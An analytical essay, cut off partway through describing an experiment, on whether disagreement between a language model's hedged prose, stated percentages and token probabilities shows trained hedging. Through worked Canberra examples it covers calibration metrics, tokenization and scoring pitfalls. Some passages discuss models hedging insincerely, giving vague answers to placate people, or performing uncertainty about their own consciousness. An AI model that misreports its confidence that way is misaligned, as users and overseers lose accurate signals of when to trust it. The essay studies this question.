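# Whether Disagreement in a Language Model's Confidence Between Answer Formats Signals Trained Hedging

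## The inference from hedged prose to trained caution

A large language model can express confidence in its wording, such as a flat assertion or a "probably", or as a percentage. Researchers can also look at the probabilities it computes as it predicts each next piece of text. These signs often disagree. A model may hedge in prose, with words like "might" or "I am not sure", yet appear almost certain of the same answer when its confidence is elicited in another format. One explanation is that the later stages of training taught the model to sound cautious regardless of how unsure it is. A reader who accepts this explanation will learn to ignore the hedges, and will miss real warnings if it is wrong.

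### One question in four formats

Suppose a researcher tests one model on the question "What is the capital of Australia?" in four ways. In prose, the model replies, "It may be Canberra, but I am not certain." It picks Canberra every time from a list of four cities. Asked for a percentage, it writes 95%, and it assigns a probability of 0.97 to the letter beside Canberra.

The prose answer is the easiest to get but the hardest to interpret. A researcher can ask the question alone and see whether the model hedges, or ask for hedges, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) does by telling an uncertain model to "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer". The researcher then has to turn the words into a number. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses a second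 language model to estimate, from the wording alone, how probable a reader would think the claim. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) uses ten crowdworkers for each of seven languages, who marked the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer suggested. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. A researcher therefore has no exact figure for "may be" to compare with the 95%.

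A single forced choice, in which the model must pick a listed option without qualifying it, doesn't show how confident the model is. Researchers therefore repeat the question and compute sampling agreement, the share of samples in which the model gives the same answer. Terranova and colleagues draw ten samples per question. Yona and colleagues do the same with open answers, drawing twenty more after the first and counting how many contradict it. Sampling agreement also depends on how the software draws the samples. If it always takes the most likely option, the model will pick Canberra ten times out of ten even when it gives Canberra a probability of 0.4 and each of the other three cities 0.2.

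Researchers get a stated number by asking the model for one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a separate request after the model has answered, asks for only an integer from 0 to 100, and describes 70 as moderately confident. Other researchers ask for the answer and the score in a single reply, so that the model is not rating something it has already committed to. Either way, the model writes the number as text, just as it writes the hedge, and the numbers have patterns of their own. The models that Terranova and colleagues tested, for example, favored multiples of five.

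Before a model writes each token, which is a word or piece of a word, it computes a probability for every token it could write. For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the letters A to D and divide each by their sum, which excludes the probability the model gave to other text. A free-text answer may contain several tokens, so researchers must choose whether to multiply their probabilities, correct for length, or use some other rule. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several such rules in use, all called token confidence.

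### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences, weighted by group size. AUROC instead measures the chance that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5.

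For example, a model might answer twenty questions, giving 90% confidence to ten answers, of which seven are right, and 60% to the other ten, of which five are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. The AUROC compares each of the twelve correct answers with each of the eight wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 35 pairs (7 × 5), the lower in 15 (5 × 3), and the same in the other 46. Counting ties as half gives 58 out of 96, or about 0.60.

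If the model writes 60% beside all twenty answers and twelve are right, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Similarly, a hedge that appears on every answer can match the model's average accuracy and still be useless for identifying errors. AUROC is therefore more informative than ECE for testing the claim that hedging does not vary with uncertainty. It is still an indirect measure, because it compares hedges with correctness, and a model can be fully confident and wrong.

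Terranova and colleagues measured confidence in all these ways in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probability was the best calibrated, followed by sampling agreement, prose hedges and then stated numbers. When a smaller set of models answered without options, prose hedges did better than token probability, with an ECE of 0.490 against 0.537. Both scores are poor, but the ranking doesn't support treating the 95% as the model's real opinion and the hedge as a distortion of it.

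### What the stages of training do

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text in an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a news story or a forum thread but does not reliably behave like an assistant. All later training is called post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests with good responses. Preference training then uses judgments about which responses are better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, training then adjusts the original model's parameters to maximize the predicted ratings.

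A model can pick up a writing style at any of these stages. Preference training seems the most likely source of a style that doesn't track the model's uncertainty, because raters see the response but not the model's probabilities. If they prefer answers that sound careful, training will reward such answers even on questions where the model had no uncertainty.

### The argument, premise by premise

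Applied to the Australian case, the inference runs as follows.

1. The model has one degree of belief that Canberra is the capital.
2. Every format reports that belief.
3. Three of the formats show near-certainty, and only the prose hedges.
4. Prose style is what post-training shapes.
5. The hedge is therefore an artifact of post-training and carries no information about the model's uncertainty.

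*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment with 100 questions, three small commercial models and three tones of request, makes a more guarded version of this inference. It suggests that the default level of hedging on matters of opinion "may be a learned behavior induced during post-training", a way to avoid being wrong or giving offense, and that human raters "may prefer cautious, multi-perspective responses over decisive ones". Its evidence is that the average hedging score on opinion questions, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 2.38 when the prompt welcomed caveats to 0.43 when it demanded a straight answer with no qualifiers.

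That is a large drop, but a prompt that forbids qualifiers will remove sincere ones too. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed by declaring that eating meat is unethical, then added that it had dropped the qualifiers on request and that doing so had been misleading. The experiment measured style and did not check whether the answers were correct. Its results are also hard to apply to a question like the one about Canberra, because the average hedging score on factual questions in a neutral tone was 0.07, so there was hardly any default caution to explain.

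A second version concerns questions about the model itself. The post *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* notes that Anthropic's recent Claude models say they do not know whether they are conscious, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro say they are not. The post considers two explanations for Claude's answer. Either training rewarded expressions of uncertainty, or the model was given reasons for being uncertain, was free to disagree, and found them persuasive. The post leans toward the first and asks Anthropic to clarify. Post-training contributes to the hedge under both explanations, but they differ on whether the hedge reflects a considered position.

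A result from Terranova and colleagues casts doubt on the first two premises. When the prompt asked only for the option letter, the letter probabilities had a mean ECE of 0.11. When the prompt gave five worked examples and asked for a hedged answer, the mean ECE of those same probabilities was 0.28. Some of the difference may come from the longer prompt. But if asking for hedged wording changes the letter probabilities themselves, the researcher cannot assume that a single fixed belief underlies the model's answers in every format.

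The fourth premise is true, but it doesn't apply only to prose. Post-training also shapes the stated number, since the model writes that too, and it affects the token probabilities. In the same experiments, instruction tuning made token probability and sampling agreement worse calibrated, while it generally improved the calibration of hedges and stated numbers. On this evidence alone, there is more reason to distrust a tuned model's inner reading than its wording.

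Sources also disagree about whether post-training makes models hedge more or less. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty, so RLHF produces models that assert by default. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that deployed models were reluctant to express uncertainty even when they answered wrongly, and identified a bias against expressing it in the preference data. When Yona and colleagues tested five models from the Gemini and GPT families with a plain prompt, the models produced no hedges. Those models are now old, and a developer may well have trained a later one to hedge more. But the inference holds only if post-training added hedges to the model in question, which has to be established for each model because it is not a general property of post-training.

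### Where a hedge came from and what it follows

The conclusion of the argument is that post-training produced the hedge and that the hedge does not vary with the model's uncertainty. These are separate claims, so both, either one alone, or neither could be true.

| | Varies with the model's uncertainty | Does not vary with it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training produced the hedge | The model learned to hedge when its confidence is low | The model learned a cautious manner and uses it regardless |
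| The hedge comes from pretraining text | The model imitates writers who hedge when they are unsure | The model imitates a kind of writing that hedges by habit |

Only the top right cell is the kind of trained hedging that the inference needs. The top left cell is also possible, and some researchers aim for it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which fine-tunes a model so that its hedges match its confidence. The method sorts confidence levels into bins and assigns each bin a phrase, based on a meta-analysis of how people understand 35 common expressions from "impossible" to "definite". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that the method improved the calibration of hedges. The hedges it teaches all come from post-training, but ignoring them would be a mistake.

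The published aims of at least two developers call for hedging that is trained but not insincere. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. Hedging makes a right answer rank lower and a wrong answer rank higher, so a model does best by hedging where it is likely to be mistaken. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) counts "deliberately vague or non-committal answers", given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as breaches of honesty. The two documents show that calling a hedge trained is different from calling it insincere, though neither shows what the training achieved.

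Evidence that training caused a model's hedging can be quite direct and still leave open whether the hedges track the model's uncertainty. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, before and after preference training on ratings from another language model. On one benchmark, "appears to be" and its variants rose from 649 occurrences to 1,252. The training added those hedges, but we cannot tell from the count alone whether they appeared in the descriptions that the model was least sure of.

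Anthropic has investigated where Claude's remarks about its own nature come from. For its Claude Mythos Preview system card, it used influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples contributed to an output. It often traced the remarks to material about the model's character, particularly about uncertainty over consciousness. Anthropic still considers the hedging appropriate, because the model probably has no reliable view of its own internal states. It also finds the model's attraction to the subject excessive and in some cases "overly performative". The hedging can be both trained and appropriate even if the model is too drawn to the subject. Eleos AI Research, which assessed the model from outside, found that it expressed uncertainty when asked whether it was conscious but usually gave a qualified yes when pressed. This is a small example of a gap between formats,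 on a question whose answer nobody can check.

Kyle Fish, an Anthropic researcher, had earlier said the aim was for such answers to reflect the company's own uncertainty. A hedge trained for that purpose might follow the evidence quite well but have little to do with any probability inside the model, so anyone who says a hedge "tracks uncertainty" needs to specify whose uncertainty they mean.

How well hedges track errors is also a matter of degree, which the table does not show. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged unprompted on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, but the hedges separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.56. A habit of hedging equally on all answers would not by itself produce that difference in rates. A mixture of habit and weak sensitivity to error would, and so would a sincere model that often fails to notice its mistakes. Yona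 and colleagues use the term "unnecessary hedging" for doubt expressed about claims of which the model is certain. The term is useful because it describes a mismatch without implying a cause.

### Other explanations of the same gap

People hedge for reasons other than uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues review research in which speakers hedge more toward someone of higher status, and more when the consequences are serious. A model that learned from human writing could follow these norms in conversation but have no chance to follow them when it must answer with a single letter. OpenAI also writes a difference between formats into its instructions, which tell its models to express doubt in ordinary conversational words, avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, and be more explicit about uncertainty when the stakes are high. A gap of this kind is a legitimate format effect, because the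 model's belief is the same in both formats and only the conventions for expressing it differ.

The formats may also amount to different questions. An open question allows any city, an objection to the wording, or no answer, while a multiple-choice question allows only the four listed options, so confidence in one of them can justifiably be higher. The disagreement may also come from a readout error, in which the method of extracting or scoring confidence distorts it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that the choice of measurement can change whether stated confidence or token confidence looks better, even when the answers are identical.

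The remaining rival explanation is that the prose is right and the number is wrong, which would produce the same gap as trained caution. On a hard ten-option test, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. If the model in the invented case is right about capitals 70% of the time when it writes 95%, then "I am not certain" was the better report, and the percentage needs explaining.

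### How far the gap alone should move an opinion

Bayes' rule quantifies how much an observation favors one hypothesis over another. The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. When both hypotheses predict the observation, the ratio is near 1 and the odds change little.

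Nobody has measured these rates, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that hedged prose appears alongside confident readings in 90% of cases where trained hedging is at work, and in 60% of cases where the cause is a legitimate format effect. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who began with even odds would end with odds of 1.5 to 1, raising their probability of trained hedging from 50% to 60%.

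Even odds are a generous starting point, because trained hedging requires both that post-training produced the hedge and that the hedge ignores uncertainty. Someone who gives the first claim a 50% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first is true, starts at 25%. If the gap is again 60% likely under all other explanations combined, the odds rise from 1 to 3 to 1 to 2, and the probability from 25% to 33%. Finding the same gap on a thousand more questions will not keep raising the probability, since a model with a settled convention for prose would show the gap on all of them.

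A different observation can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose researchers find that the model hedges as often on questions where its repeated answers agree as on questions where they differ. Suppose also, again for illustration, that among models with the gap, this pattern appears in 80% of those with trained hedging and 20% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and the probability of trained hedging rises from 33% to 67%.

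## How honest confidence can differ between formats

Suppose a model has one fixed belief about the capital of Australia and no trained habit of hedging. It gives Canberra a probability of 0.45, Sydney 0.25, Melbourne 0.05 and Perth 0.02, and divides the remaining 0.23 among all other answers. It is much less sure than the model in the earlier example, which makes the arithmetic easier to see. These figures determine what an honest report would look like in each format, and therefore how much disagreement to expect before considering post-training.

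### Listed options and yes-or-no questions

When someone asks the open question, the model's honest confidence in Canberra is 0.45. Now suppose the question lists Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, and the model trusts that one of them is right. It can rule out everything else, so it drops the 0.23 and divides each remaining probability by their sum:

P(Canberra | one of the four) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.02) = 0.45 / 0.77 ≈ 0.58

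Canberra is 1.8 times as probable as Sydney in both formats, but its probability rises from 0.45 in the open question to 0.58 in the list. Because this crosses one half, the honest wording changes from "it may be Canberra" to "it is probably Canberra."

The division assumes that the wrong options carry no information. But quiz writers like to include tempting wrong answers, and Sydney is the obvious one when the answer is Canberra. If the model thinks this list is twice as likely to appear when Canberra is the right answer as when any of the other three is, its confidence should be (2 × 0.45) / (2 × 0.45 + 0.32), or about 0.74. A figure above 0.58 can therefore also be honest, but anyone defending one has to explain what the model could have inferred from the options.

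Adding "none of the above" as a fifth option can remove the effect. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) has the model write a probability for each candidate answer and for "none of the above". The model can then assign the 0.23 to that option, and Canberra should stay at 0.45.

Narrowing the question to a single city can even reverse the answer. The model gives Canberra a probability of 0.45, more than any other city, so Canberra is its best guess about which city is the capital. But its best guess about whether Canberra is the capital is no, because the other answers total 0.55. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, discuss a student with offers from four law schools who has a 38% chance of choosing Yale. "Yale" is a fine guess about where he will go, but a poor one if the question is whether he will go to Yale. They conclude that whether a guess is acceptable depends on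 the question as well as the guesser's confidence. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) finds a tension here, since rational inquiry also seems to require guesses that cohere. However that tension is resolved, only the guesses conflict. The probability of Canberra is 0.45 under both questions, so an honest model would write 45% both times.

### What a forced choice reveals

A model that must pick one of the four cities does best to pick Canberra every time, which makes it right with probability 0.58, compared with about 0.45 if it picked each city in proportion to its probability. A model that gave Canberra 0.99 would also pick it every time, so the picks show only which city the model considers most likely and are no evidence against a hedge.

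*Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) expresses this limit using scoring rules, which give a penalty based on the report and the true outcome. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong pick and 0 for a right one, the best report is the most likely outcome. No scoring rule makes the probability of that outcome the best report if the report contains only that probability.

Suppose one person gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4, and another gives the reverse. Both should report 0.6 as their highest probability. If a penalty rule makes 0.6 the best report for both, it also makes 0.6 a best report for a third person whose beliefs are halfway between theirs, because that person's expected penalty for any report is the average of the other two's. But the third person gives each city 0.5 and should report 0.5. Naming the city along with the number removes this problem, so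 researchers should always tie a stated number to a particular answer.

For the same reason, letter probabilities may not measure belief. If training rewards a model for correct picks, the model gets the most reward by putting nearly all its probability on the letter beside Canberra, even though its belief in that answer is only 0.58. A letter probability of 0.97 would then be how likely the model is to choose that letter. Reading it as a 97% belief would be a readout error, and the hedge in the prose could be accurate.

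Sampling software can further raise agreement among samples without any change in the model's belief. Most of it has a temperature setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the letter probabilities match the belief. At a temperature of 1, samples will name Canberra 58% of the time. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, and Canberra's share rises to 76%. Near zero, it approaches 100%.

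### How much a reply asserts

In prose, a model's answer can be more or less specific. "Canberra or Sydney" is true with probability 0.70, and "not Perth" with probability 0.98. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people who guess trade accuracy against informativeness, and that different trade-offs are reasonable as long as a guess does not include an answer while leaving out a likelier one. "Canberra or Sydney" meets this constraint, but "Canberra or Melbourne" does not, because it leaves out Sydney, which is likelier than Melbourne. A model that writes "Canberra, or possibly Sydney" and then picks Canberra from a list has followed the same ranking both times.

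A hedge in a longer reply may apply to several claims together. Suppose someone asks for a description of Canberra, and the model replies that the city lies inland, that an American architect designed it and that its central lake is artificial. If the model gives each claim a probability of 0.9 and the claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Independence matters much more with ten such claims, whose joint probability is about 0.35 if they are independent but could otherwise be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

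A model that would put 90% on every sentence of a reply can honestly open with "I may have some of this wrong," because the reply as a whole is more likely to contain an error than any one sentence is. This is a version of the preface paradox, in which an author has good reason to believe each statement in a book and also to believe that the book contains an error. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) splits a long answer into separate claims, each with its own confidence, so it is clear what each confidence applies to. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) adds that calibration over whole responses can't be found by adding up calibration over their claims. A researcher who compares an opening hedge with the confidence in one sentence is comparing two different propositions. The model may also soften its wording to be polite, which doesn't change any of these probabilities.

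### Several wordings for one answer

Token probabilities apply to specific wordings, and the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose, for simplicity, that the probability of the model naming a city equals its confidence in that city. It names Canberra with probability 0.45, split among three wordings: 0.25 for a reply that starts with "Canberra", 0.15 for "The capital is Canberra" and 0.05 for "It's Canberra". A researcher who checks only the most likely wording will find 0.25, a little over half of the model's confidence in Canberra.

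*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. Its main example is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options. A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that is not on the list. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can win. The paper also reports that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" first once the option read "U.S. of A." The ranking changed because the model gave one spelling a much lower probability than the other, not because it had new information about population.

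Dividing by the sum over the listed options doesn't repair the damage. In the table, each of the other cities has only one wording.

| City | Open belief | Belief given the list | Likeliest wording | Likeliest wording, divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Perth | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

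Canberra now ties with Sydney, although the model thinks it almost twice as likely. The right correction is to add up all the wordings that mean the same thing. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, write it as

P(G | x) = Σ P(z | x), summed over every wording z in G,

where x is the question and G is the set of wordings that express one answer. For Canberra this gives 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.45. In practice nobody can list every wording, so Wiegreffe and colleagues offer a check. Competition cannot change which option wins if the probability outside the listed wordings is smaller than the leader's margin over the runner-up. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left over, and "puddle" can't catch up even if all of it belongs there. In the Canberra example 0.43 is left over and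 the margin is zero, so the check fails. Passing it would protect only the choice, however. The true confidence in the whirlpool bath could still be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65.

Holtzman and colleagues use a different correction. They divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt such as "the answer is:". Suppose "Canberra" has a probability of 0.25 after the question and 0.0005 after the generic prompt, while "It's Canberra" has 0.05 and 0.0001. Both ratios are 500, so the rarer wording no longer gets a lower score. These ratios are useful for ranking options, but they are not probabilities, so comparing them with a hedge or a percentage makes no sense.

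Listing the options in the prompt narrows the set of possible answers and also reduces competition between wordings of the same answer, because it encourages the model to use the listed ones. For example, without the list, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.25 and all wordings of that answer a combined probability of 0.45. If the list raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.58, the rise from 0.25 to 0.45 corrects a readout error, and only the rise from 0.45 to 0.58 is a change in honest confidence.

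### From words to tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It might cut "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra". If the model gives "Can" a probability of 0.26, and then gives "berra" a probability of 0.96 after "Can", the probability of "Canberra" is their product, about 0.25.

Researchers often replace the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* does, so that long answers don't score low merely for being long. For two tokens, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, which turns 0.25 into 0.50. Neither figure is the model's confidence that Canberra is the capital, and 0.50 isn't the probability of any event.

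The same string can also come from different token sequences. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary that contains a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" can then be cab, c/a/b, ca/b or c/ab. The tokenizer always produces one default split, but the model gives the others some probability too. The probability of a string S is therefore

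P(S) = Σ P(T), summed over every token sequence T that spells S,

where P(T) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

If the default split of "Canberra" into tokens has probability 0.245 and two other splits have 0.004 and 0.001, the string's total probability is 0.25. Counting only the default split can understate the model's confidence but never overstate it, because probabilities can't be negative. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argued for using the full sum on principle. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proved that computing it exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers can estimate the sum by sampling splits and weighting each one according to how likely the sampling method was to choose it. Chirkova and colleagues did this and found that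 the correction was usually tiny, though larger for long and rare words. It is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between formats for a familiar city name.

Spaces also affect the measured probabilities. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows, so "D" and " D" are different tokens. In Meta's Llama 3.1 they are tokens 35 and 423, according to *Mind the Gap* (2025). If Canberra is option D and the prompt ends with "Answer:", the model would normally continue with " D". Some researchers read the probability of that token. Others put the space at the end of the prompt and read the probability of "D", although the tokenizer would not normally split the text there. The text looks the same either way, but the difference in probability is sometimes large enough to change which model scores best on a test.

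Attaching the space to the front of a word also means that no token marks where the word ends. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, point out that "matron" may consist of " mat" and "ron". The usual calculation then always makes "mat" at least as probable as "matron", even after "I was a", where "matron" is far more natural. In the extreme case used in their proof, " mat" is certain and "ron" is certain to follow, so each word gets a probability of 1 and the total is 2. The remedy is to include the probability that the next token begins a new word. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) derives a formula for tokenizers that mark the ends of words rather than the beginnings.

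A reply that starts with "Canberra" may continue with ", I think" or "or Sydney". Of the 0.25 probability on "Canberra", perhaps 0.10 belongs to replies that end with the name and 0.15 to replies that go on to qualify it. A researcher who measures only the probability of the name will count the hedged replies as confidence in Canberra, and may then report that the model's token probabilities contradict its hedges.

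### Honest change or readout error

One way to classify these effects is by whether the difference would remain after a perfect reading of the same outputs. The rise from 0.45 to 0.58 would remain because the model has been given information about the answer. The gap between one claim and three would also remain. A gap that comes from omitted wordings, omitted splits or a geometric mean is a readout error, because it would disappear if the researcher did the calculation correctly.

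The space at the end of the prompt is a harder case because it changes the input and therefore the model's output probabilities, and summing probabilities afterward can't undo that. But a space is not evidence about Australia. If the model has a fixed belief, at least one of the prompts measures it badly. Otherwise, the model has no belief independent of the prompt, which would undermine the first premise of the inference to trained hedging. I find bad measurement the more natural explanation for a stray space, but less so the more the answer depends on trivial changes.

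The scoring context, meaning the text placed before an answer when its token probability is read, raises the same problem. After a bare question, a chat model may be likely to start its reply with "The capital of Australia is", so "Canberra" has a low probability as the first word even if the model is sure of the answer. After "Guess:", the name is the expected next word. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* therefore requires that the stated confidence, the token score and the judgment of correctness all concern the same answer to the same question. This rule is necessary but not sufficient, because the score for that answer still depends on the context.

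### A written percentage is also text

When the model states its confidence as "45%", it is choosing among number tokens. *ConfTuner* (2025) treats the number as one token from 0 to 100. The model then has one probability distribution over cities and another over numbers. It might write 40 with probability 0.4, 45 with 0.3, 50 with 0.2 and 55 with 0.1. Software that takes the most likely token will report 40%, though the average is 45%. The 0.3 is the probability that the model writes "45", not its confidence that the answer is Canberra.

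Where the tokenizer gives each digit its own token, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, propose averaging over the digits:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), with d running from 0 to 9.

This formula uses information that is missing from the written number, but it treats the digits as independent. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 49 and 50, so the true average is 49.5. The formula takes 45 from the tens digit and then adds the units digit that follows whichever tens digit the model wrote, which gives 54 after a 4 and 45 after a 5. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept the approximation because commercial interfaces usually return probabilities for the units digit only after the tens digit that the model wrote.

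The same honest confidence also corresponds to different numbers on different scales. A confidence of 0.45 is 9 on a scale from 0 to 20, and 60 + 0.45 × 40 = 78 on a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested such scales on models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models often repeated the same few numbers and adapted poorly when the limits of the scale changed.

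A model that rounds its confidence to the nearest multiple of five stays within 2.5 points of its belief, so ordinary rounding cannot turn 45% into 95%. If a model writes 95% out of habit, the number does not report its belief, which is the same fault that the hedge is inferred to have.

### What no format can excuse

Multiplying confidence in a listed option by the probability that the right answer is on the list gives confidence on the open question. For example, 0.58 confidence in an option and a 0.77 probability that the list contains the right answer give 0.58 × 0.77 ≈ 0.45. When two reports concern the same proposition and the same answer space, their probabilities must agree, apart from rounding and vague wording. If they don't, at least one report is wrong or the model has no single belief.

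The conversion also shows how much of the gap between formats a list of options can explain. The earlier model assigned 0.97 to the letter beside Canberra but wrote that it was not certain. Suppose its prose amounts to a confidence of 0.5, and suppose the letter probability expresses belief and not merely a choice. These figures are consistent only if the model gives a probability of about 0.52 (0.5 / 0.97) to the answer being on the list. It would then have to assign nearly all the remaining probability to unlisted places, and less than 0.02 to Sydney, Melbourne and Perth combined. A researcher can test this by asking the model how likely it is that the capital is one of the four cities. If it answers 95%, the list cannot explain the gap, because the prose confidence should then be about 0.92 (0.97 × 0.95) instead of 0.5.

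Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, turn part of this into formal tests. Confidence in an answer should stay within a small margin, ε, when either the prompt or the answer is reworded without changing its meaning. A fixed belief implies both conditions. They also require confidence to differ by more than ε between answers with different meanings. A fixed belief does not imply this, since a model can honestly find two cities equally likely to be the right answer.

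Their simulation shows why calibration alone would miss some failures. An estimator based only on each question's difficulty, regardless of the answer given, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such an estimator might assign 0.45 to each of the four cities in the Canberra question. Those probabilities would sum to 1.8, but the total can't exceed 1 when only one answer can be right.

If k options exclude one another and cover every possibility, their probabilities sum to 1, so the likeliest option must have a probability of at least 1/k. That minimum is 0.25 for four options and 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. A model that picks Canberra as the likeliest of four options and then writes 15% as its confidence in that pick contradicts itself. It could honestly write 15% for Canberra on the open question, which has no such minimum because unlisted answers can account for the rest. The same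 limit applies to verbal hedges, so a model whose leading option is at 0.25 can say "I'm only guessing" but not "it's almost certainly not Canberra".

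## Experiments that change the format or the scoring

Honest reports of one fixed belief can differ somewhat between answer formats. In experiments on both people and language models, the differences are often too large to be honest reports of a single belief, and many occur without any hedging.

### People who produce and judge the same ranges

When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains an unknown number, the range is usually too narrow. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, on average only 30% to 35% of the true values fell within participants' 90% ranges.

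*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) tested whether people are less overconfident when they judge someone else's ranges than when they produce their own. Twenty students each gave 120 ranges for the populations of countries, 40 each at 50%, 75% and 100% confidence. Twenty other students each received one of these sets and estimated how likely each range was to contain the true population. Overconfidence was the average probability minus the share of ranges that were right. It was significantly lower among the students who judged ranges, at about 10 percentage points. When these students then produced their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group, so the difference came from the task.

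The proposed explanation is naive sampling, in which people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative of all such cases. A student asked about Burma's population might recall the populations of three other Asian countries and, to be 100% sure, give the smallest and the largest as limits. But Burma is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four countries, so its population falls outside the limits half the time. With n recalled countries, the chance that it falls inside is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is still only 75% for seven countries.

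A student who judges a range also recalls a few countries, but reports the share of them that lie inside it. This estimate is rough, but its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel. When Hansson and colleagues simulated both tasks with data on 188 countries, the produced ranges showed severe overconfidence and the judged ranges almost none. They suggest that the judges' remaining 10 points of overconfidence arose because the two groups recalled some of the same countries. A judge who recalls the same three countries that set the limits will find all three inside and feel certain. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which presents a later sampling model of human judgment, explains the narrow ranges in much the same way and treats the good calibration of judged ranges as an established finding.

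The students had no reason to be more polite in one task than in the other. Both tasks asked about the same things, so this is not a legitimate format effect. The students who produced ranges made an honest mistake in turning limited knowledge into the requested form. A language model may not recall examples in this way, so the mechanism may not carry over. Still, the experiment shows that a large gap between formats can arise without insincerity or training in caution.

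### The same answers in three scoring contexts

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* holds a language model's answer fixed and changes the method of measuring confidence in it. The experiment covers five post-trained open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four collections of short-answer questions, for 20 model-collection pairs. A prompt asked each model for only its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The researchers kept the guess, the stated probability and the verdict on correctness. They then computed the guess's token score, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, when the guess followed each of three different pieces of text.

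In the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply starts with the guess. In the "Answer:" context, that word moves from the end of the user's message to the start of the reply. In the "Guess:" context, the user's message is the original prompt and the reply opens with "Guess:", as it did when the model first wrote the answer.

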